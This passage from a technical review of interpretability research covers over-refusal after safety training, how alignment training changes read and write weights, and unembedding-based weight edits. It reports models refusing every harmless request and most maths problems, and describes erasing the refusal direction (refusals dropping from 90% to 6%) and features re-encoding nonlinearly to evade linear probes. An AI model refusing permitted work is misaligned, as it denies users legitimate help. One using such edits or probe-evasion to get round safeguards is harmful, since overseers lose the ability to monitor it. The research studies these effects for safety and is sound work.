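To test this, the researchers had GPT-4o remove the harmful content from the training requests and keep the rest. A Llama 3 model refused 3.6% of these harmless versions before safety training. After training only on harmful requests, it refused every harmless version. Adding ordinary harmless requests to the training lowered the refusal rate to 71%, and to 45% for the versions reworded to resemble the originals least.

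Xue and colleagues then trained the model to answer harmless requests of this kind. When 248 of these examples replaced about 22,000 general ones, the model's refusal rate fell from 57% to 21% on everyday requests and from 96% to 1% on school mathematics problems. It still refused 59% of requests on a benchmark designed to provoke over-refusal.

With the narrower trigger, the share of harmful requests that the model did not refuse rose from 1.4% to 8.0% on one benchmark, from 0% to 3% on another, and from 0% to 2.1% on a third. Xue and colleagues detected refusals by searching for phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot", so these figures don't show how many of the answers were dangerous.

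## Which read and write weights alignment training changes

Weng and colleagues found that MLPs write more refusal after post-training, but their measure can't show whether the read weights or the write weights changed. Ruscio and Thompson compared the weights before and after alignment training, meaning supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on example answers or preference methods such as DPO. They examined which residual stream directions the weights changed most along, and found different patterns for read and write matrices.

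### How a gradient reaches read and write weights

Training adjusts each weight according to the gradient of the loss. For a matrix $W$ that turns an input $a$ into an output $y = Wa$, the gradient is a sum over tokens:

$$\nabla_W \mathcal{L} = \sum_t \delta_t\, a_t^\top$$

Here $a_t$ is the input at token $t$. The upstream gradient $\delta_t$ measures how the loss would change if the output at that token changed.

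A read matrix takes the normalised residual stream as its input, so the stream enters this formula through $a_t$. Each row of the gradient is a weighted sum of stream vectors, and the training objective affects only the coefficients. A write matrix adds its output to the stream, so the stream enters through $\delta_t$, which depends on the objective.

For example, suppose one row of a query matrix reads two tokens whose stream vectors are (10, 1) and (10, −1). If the upstream gradients for that row are 1 and 0.5, the row's gradient is (15, 0.5). A different objective might give upstream gradients of 1 and −0.5, which make the row's gradient (5, 1.5). Both row gradients lie mostly along the first coordinate because both inputs are large there. If the upstream gradients were 1 and −1, however, the first coordinate would cancel and the row's gradient would be (0, 2).

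For write matrices, the direction of the upstream gradient matters instead. In ordinary next-word training, the gradient at the final stream is a combination of unembedding vectors, $\sum_t p_t U_t - U_y$, where $p_t$ is the model's probability for token $t$ and $y$ is the correct token. Earlier layers receive this gradient only after it has passed back through the later layers, which can change its direction.

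### The relative subspace fraction

To measure where a weight change $\Delta W$ points, Ruscio and Thompson define the relative subspace fraction (RSF):

$$\text{RSF} = \frac{\lVert \Delta W\,\Pi\rVert^2 / \lVert\Delta W\rVert^2}{k/d}\ \text{ for reads}, \qquad \frac{\lVert \Pi\,\Delta W\rVert^2/\lVert\Delta W\rVert^2}{k/d}\ \text{ for writes.}$$

The matrix $\Pi$ projects onto $k$ chosen perpendicular directions in a stream of width $d$, and $\lVert\cdot\rVert^2$ is the sum of squared entries. The numerator is the share of the change that lies in those directions, and $k/d$ is the share expected by chance. An RSF of 1 means the change is no more concentrated in these directions than a random change would be.

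The analysis used two sets of 50 directions. The main input directions are those along which a layer's inputs vary most on Wikipedia text. The main prediction directions are those that the unembedding amplifies most.

Even when the RSF is high, only a small part of the change lies in the 50 directions. In a stream 4,096 numbers wide, an RSF of 2 means that 2.4% of the change lies in them. The RSF also doesn't measure the size of the change, so it can't be used to tell whether alignment training changes read matrices more than write matrices.

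### Results in 14 comparisons

The researchers compared seven base models from the Llama 3, OLMo 2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral families with their aligned versions, which gave 14 comparisons. The table shows the average RSF.

| Matrices | Main input directions | Main prediction directions |
|---|---|---|
| Query and key (direct reads) | 2.08 | 1.10 |
| Value and MLP input (internal reads) | 1.36 | 1.06 |
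| Attention output and MLP output (writes) | 1.28 | 1.10 |

Changes to the query and key matrices aligned more closely with the input directions than with the prediction directions in all 14 comparisons, with input scores from 1.22 to 3.14. Changes to the write matrices had close to random alignment with the prediction directions, with scores from 1.03 to 1.21.

The main result for reads (2.08) uses the input directions, while the main result for writes (1.10) uses the prediction directions. Reads and writes differ in the input directions (2.08 and 1.28) but not in the prediction directions. Write changes also favour the input directions slightly more than the prediction directions.

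The strongest result is for attention, because a neuron's read vectors belong to the middle row, where the score is only 1.36. Within gated MLPs, the gate vectors scored higher than the linear input vectors in 10 of 12 comparisons, though the differences were small. Alignment training may therefore favour the main input directions more when it changes whether a neuron opens than when it changes how much the neuron then writes.

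The 14 comparisons also overlap. The SFT and DPO versions of Tulu 3 scored almost the same for direct reads (2.17 and 2.18) because DPO started from the SFT version and changed it little. Measuring each stage separately can show more. In OLMo-2-7B, the whole change from base model to DPO scored 1.70, but the DPO stage alone scored 2.67.

### Why the stage of training matters more than the objective

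Ordinary pretraining also produces the pattern, which suggests that it doesn't come from alignment objectives. Ruscio and Thompson measured the last 15,000 steps of pretraining in Pythia-410M, a small open model, and found that the query and key changes scored 3.30 in the input directions.

They then fine-tuned this model briefly and continued training from the same point in three ways, for 128 steps each:

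| Continued training | Query and key, input directions | Write matrices, prediction directions |
|---|---|---|
| Next-word prediction on Wikipedia | 6.91 | 1.42 |
| SFT | 3.52 | 1.42 |
| DPO | 3.74 | 1.42 |

All three objectives gave the same basic pattern. The higher read score for next-word prediction may reflect the data, since the researchers used the same Wikipedia collection for that training and for finding the input directions. The DPO run did not reliably teach the model the preferences, so it is weak evidence about successful alignment training.

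Most of the relationship between the write matrices and the prediction directions forms early in pretraining. In Pythia-410M, the 50 main directions of the upstream gradient overlapped most with the prediction directions at step 1,000, with an overlap of 0.242, where 1 means identical and chance is 0.049. The RSF of the write weights peaked at 2.52 at the same step, then fell to 1.30 by the end of pretraining. OLMo-2-1B and Amber-7B showed a similar rise and fall.

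By the time alignment training begins, the upstream gradients still have a clear structure but lie mostly outside the prediction directions. During SFT of OLMo-2-1B, 50 of the residual stream's 2,048 directions contained 55% to 59% of the gradient's variance, but they overlapped with the prediction directions barely more than expected by chance. Alignment training therefore gives write matrices a structured signal that a measure based on the unembedding largely misses.

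The training objective can still matter. E5-Mistral-7B learned to give related texts similar vectors instead of predicting words, and its write changes scored 1.71 in the prediction directions, well above the highest score in the alignment comparisons.

Other ways of describing weight changes give mixed evidence on whether the training objective matters. Qi, Tang and Zhu (2026), in *GRRR*, split each pretrained matrix into routes, each of which reads one direction, writes another and has its own strength. Across 12 series of post-trained models, they found no clear difference in these terms between SFT and reinforcement learning. *The Path Not Taken* (2025) found that reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers avoided the weights that dominate a simplified version of each matrix, while SFT targeted them. The objective may therefore affect which weights change even when it has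 little effect on the RSF.

To test which changes mattered, Qi and colleagues removed the changes to the strengths of existing routes but kept the changes that connected read directions to different write directions or used new directions. In 24 of the 25 cases where post-training had improved mathematics scores, the resulting model scored within 4.3 points of the fully trained one. The exception, a small model trained to imitate a much larger one, lost 20.3 points. On mathematics, at least, post-training seems to work mostly by changing which inputs lead to which outputs, so its effect can't be assigned to the read side or the write side alone.

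### What the optimiser does to the gradient

The optimiser weakens the read pattern when it turns gradients into weight changes. Ruscio and Thompson used Adam, a standard optimiser that divides each weight's step by a running estimate of its recent gradient size. In the earlier example, the gradient is (15, 0.5) and the first coordinate's share is 99.9%. Adam's first step would change both weights by the same amount, reducing that share to 50%.

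In Pythia-410M the effect was smaller but clear. At the layers examined, the raw gradients for the query and key matrices had an RSF of 10.0 on Wikipedia text and 7.6 under SFT and DPO. Adam's steps had an RSF of 5.9 and 3.1, respectively. Adding up the raw gradients without Adam's rescaling kept the RSF between 7.4 and 10.8.

Cancellation between tokens makes the gradient smaller without changing its direction, so it does not explain the difference. More than 90% of the gradient's potential size canceled, but equally inside and outside the main input directions. Pairing each upstream gradient with the activation from a random token hardly changed the RSF.

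The gap is much larger in fully aligned models. At one layer of Llama-3.2-3B, the 50 main input directions accounted for 48% of the activations' variance but received 2.7% of the SFT change. Ruscio and Thompson attribute this to Adam's effect over a longer training run, though they measured that effect for only 128 steps.

### Which weights can carry a change

Training might also work if it changed different weights. To test this, Ruscio and Thompson trained LoRA adapters on one group of matrices at a time, with the same number of trainable parameters for each group, and measured how much the adapters reduced the loss on held-out SFT examples.

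| Matrices with adapters | Loss reduction, nats |
|---|---|
| Query and key (read-only) | 0.205 |
| Attention output and MLP output (write-only) | 0.244 |
| Value and MLP input (internal-only) | 0.250 |
| All of these | 0.248 |

Every group of matrices could adapt, and even the worst, the query and key matrices, achieved 83% of the full improvement. Alignment changes have the clearest pattern in those matrices. Write-only adapters nearly matched adapters on all matrices, though their changes were only slightly concentrated in the prediction directions (an RSF of about 1.15). The RSF alone is therefore not enough to choose where to edit. The test used only two random seeds and measured how well the model predicted example answers, so it doesn't show which weights are best to edit to add a refusal or remove a harmful ability.

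Adapting a single write matrix may be enough for some tasks. Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Adapter Placement*, measured how large a gradient each possible adapter would receive at the start of training. The largest gradient by far was at the MLP output matrix of one early layer, layer 6 in Qwen3-8B and layer 1 in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

A single adapter on that matrix had 0.7% as many trainable parameters as a full set of adapters throughout the model. It raised Llama's average score on general instruction tasks to 61.8, compared with 58.2 for the full set. Zhang and colleagues attribute the matrix's large gradient to the same product as before, here of unusually large inputs from a few neurons and a large upstream gradient.

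Ruscio and Thompson also compared how far read and write edits spread. At a layer two-thirds of the way through each model, they halved either how strongly the query and key matrices read one chosen direction or how strongly the output matrices wrote it. The read edit changed attention scores in that layer, while the write edit could change them only in later layers. In those later layers, the read edit changed attention scores 0.93 to 0.97 times as much as the write edit did in every model tested.

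These ratios compare edits of equal nominal strength, but the two edits may have changed the weights or activations by different amounts, because halving a direction changes a matrix very little if the matrix has only a small component along that direction. The experiment therefore doesn't show that read and write edits of the same actual size spread equally. It also measured attention scores, and two edits that disturb those scores equally could still have different effects on the model's output.

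### Write edits based on the unembedding

Alignment training mostly leaves the main prediction directions alone, so an edit based on the unembedding should still work afterwards. To check this, Ruscio and Thompson averaged the unembedding vectors of a group of words (capitals, continents and chemical elements) into a single direction $u$. They then edited every attention and MLP output matrix:

$$W \leftarrow W - 0.5\,u u^\top W$$

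The edit halves what each matrix writes along $u$ instead of erasing it. It lowered the log-probability of the target words by 3.01 and 3.43 nats in two base models. In six of eight aligned models, the drop was 1.94 to 2.81 nats, which divides a word's probability by about 7 to 17. Perplexity on other text rose by at most 11%, and edits along random directions had almost no effect.

The remaining two models responded weakly. Mistral-7B's drop was 0.92 nats, partly because its tokeniser splits many of the target words into pieces. Separate edits for each single-token word produced drops of 1.5 to 5.4 nats. The DPO version of OLMo-2-7B had a drop of only 0.03 nats, which the researchers could not fully explain. Their appendix also lists two other aligned versions of Mistral with almost no response.

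They split the direction into a component inside the main prediction directions and one outside them, to find out which caused the effect. They rescaled both to length one and tested each on four versions of Pythia-410M. Perplexity is relative to the unedited model.

| Direction halved | Change in target words, nats | Perplexity on other text |
|---|---|---|
| Full direction | −3.8 to −4.1 | 1.31 to 1.65 times |
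| Inside the prediction directions | −3.0 to −3.6 | 1.93 to 3.03 times |
| Outside the prediction directions | −1.3 to −1.5 | 1.00 times |
| Random direction, same edit size | −0.02 to −0.03 | 1.00 to 1.01 times |

The inside component suppresses the targets more strongly but damages other predictions. This fits the trade-off in Hakimi and colleagues' edits to memorised text, where lowering one token's score also affected tokens with similar unembedding vectors. The outside component suppresses the targets less but causes no measurable damage. Halving the strength of the full edit gave a similar drop of 1.6 to 1.7 nats but still raised perplexity by 7% to 17%, so removing the inside component worked better than weakening the whole edit.

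The split test used one small model and 60 prompts. Ruscio and Thompson also warn that suppressing a word doesn't show that the model has become safer, since the model may express the same content in other words.

### How training can route around an erased direction

Edited models often go through further training. In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026), Fel, Kowal and colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire worked out what happens when a direction stays erased during that training.

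Their simplest model has an encoder matrix $W$, a projection $P$ that erases a direction, and a linear readout $w$. The output is $\hat y = w^\top P W x$, and gradient descent changes the encoder in the direction

$$-(Pw)\;\mathbb{E}[\delta\, x]^\top,$$

where $\delta$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the output and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over examples. This is again an upstream gradient multiplied by an input. The projection removes the erased direction from the upstream gradient, so the weights that write along that direction stop changing. The old representation stays frozen, while a new one can grow in any direction that the readout still uses.

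For example, suppose the encoder stores a permitted feature in the first coordinate and an unwanted feature in the second, and the readout is (1, 2). The features are independent with variance 1, and the model predicts perfectly. Erasing the second coordinate leaves a readout of (1, 0), and under squared error the average of $\delta$ times the unwanted feature is −2. A gradient step of size 0.1 then changes the encoder's vector for the unwanted feature from (0, 1) to (0.2, 1). The erased coordinate's entry is still 1, but the unwanted feature now reaches the readout through the first coordinate.

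The new representation starts growing at the first training step. How fast it grows depends on how strongly the readout uses the surviving directions and how much the unwanted feature would reduce the training loss. If using the feature would not reduce the loss, training does not drive this growth. If a permitted feature is closely correlated with the unwanted one, the model at first relies partly on each and only slowly returns to relying fully on the unwanted one, so a short training run may preserve some of the edit's benefit.

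In a residual network, every block before the erasure receives a signal to rebuild the feature. Only the last of these blocks has frozen output weights along the erased direction. Attention can also bring the feature in from another token position.

A developer could repeatedly find the feature's new direction and erase it. Fel and colleagues tested this in a small residual network over five runs. When the erased direction stayed fixed, a linear probe could read the feature perfectly within 100 steps. When they updated the direction every 20 steps, the network eventually stored the feature as part of a product with other features. A linear probe could then barely detect the feature, but a nonlinear probe still read it almost perfectly.

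The network also used the hidden feature. Right after a fresh erasure, its accuracy was about 0.79, nearly the best possible, whereas a model without the feature could reach only 0.608. How often the direction must change to produce this effect depends on the setup. In a separate single run with similar settings, the network still used a linear representation when the direction changed every 20 steps, and switched to the product only when it changed at least every 10.

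The same thing can happen in a larger network. The researchers trained an image model to classify birds while removing linear evidence of the background at one layer. A newly trained linear probe at that layer did little better than chance, but a nonlinear probe identified the background almost perfectly. Two layers later, linear probes could identify the background again.

### Fine-tuning after a weight edit

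This analysis keeps the erasure active throughout training. After a one-off weight edit, however, later training can restore the original weights. To test whether it does, Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026, *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*) removed or weakened the refusal direction in the write matrices of five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, then fine-tuned all the weights on ordinary data.

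| Stage | Harmful requests refused |
|---|---|
| Original models | 90% |
| After the edit | 6% |
| After the edit and SFT | 61% |
| After the edit and reinforcement learning | 7% |

About 0.1% of the SFT examples were refusals, and this was enough to undo 69% of the edit's effect on average. Llama-3-8B kept 56% of the effect, while SOLAR-10.7B kept none. The two kinds of fine-tuning used different data, so the comparison doesn't show that reinforcement learning preserves edits better. An edit that made answers shorter survived SFT better on average, probably because little in the data opposed it.

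The weights showed almost no sign of this recovery. Across all the runs, fine-tuning reversed less than 0.8% of the original edit. In Oh and colleagues' shuffling experiment, by contrast, further training partly restored the original pairing of read and write vectors.

Fine-tuning changed what the matrices wrote along the refusal direction 2.9 times as much as what they wrote along random directions. But the pattern of these changes across the matrices' inputs was almost unrelated to the original pattern. Refusal could have returned through new directions, as Fel and colleagues' analysis predicts, or partly through different neurons writing along the old one. Glass and colleagues did not trace the route or erase the direction again, either of which would help distinguish these explanations.

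*Can Fine-Tuning Erase Your Edits?* (2025) reports a similar result for edited facts. Fine-tuning moved activations in a direction almost perpendicular to the edit, yet some edited facts still disappeared.

Glass and colleagues removed a safety behaviour with an edit, and fine-tuning brought it back. An edit that removes a harmful behaviour could fail similarly if later training data rewards that behaviour, even in a few examples. Checking that the erased direction is still missing from the weights would not reveal the problem. Glass and colleagues recommend retesting the behaviour itself after fine-tuning, and Fel and colleagues' results suggest also training new probes, including nonlinear ones, on the updated model.
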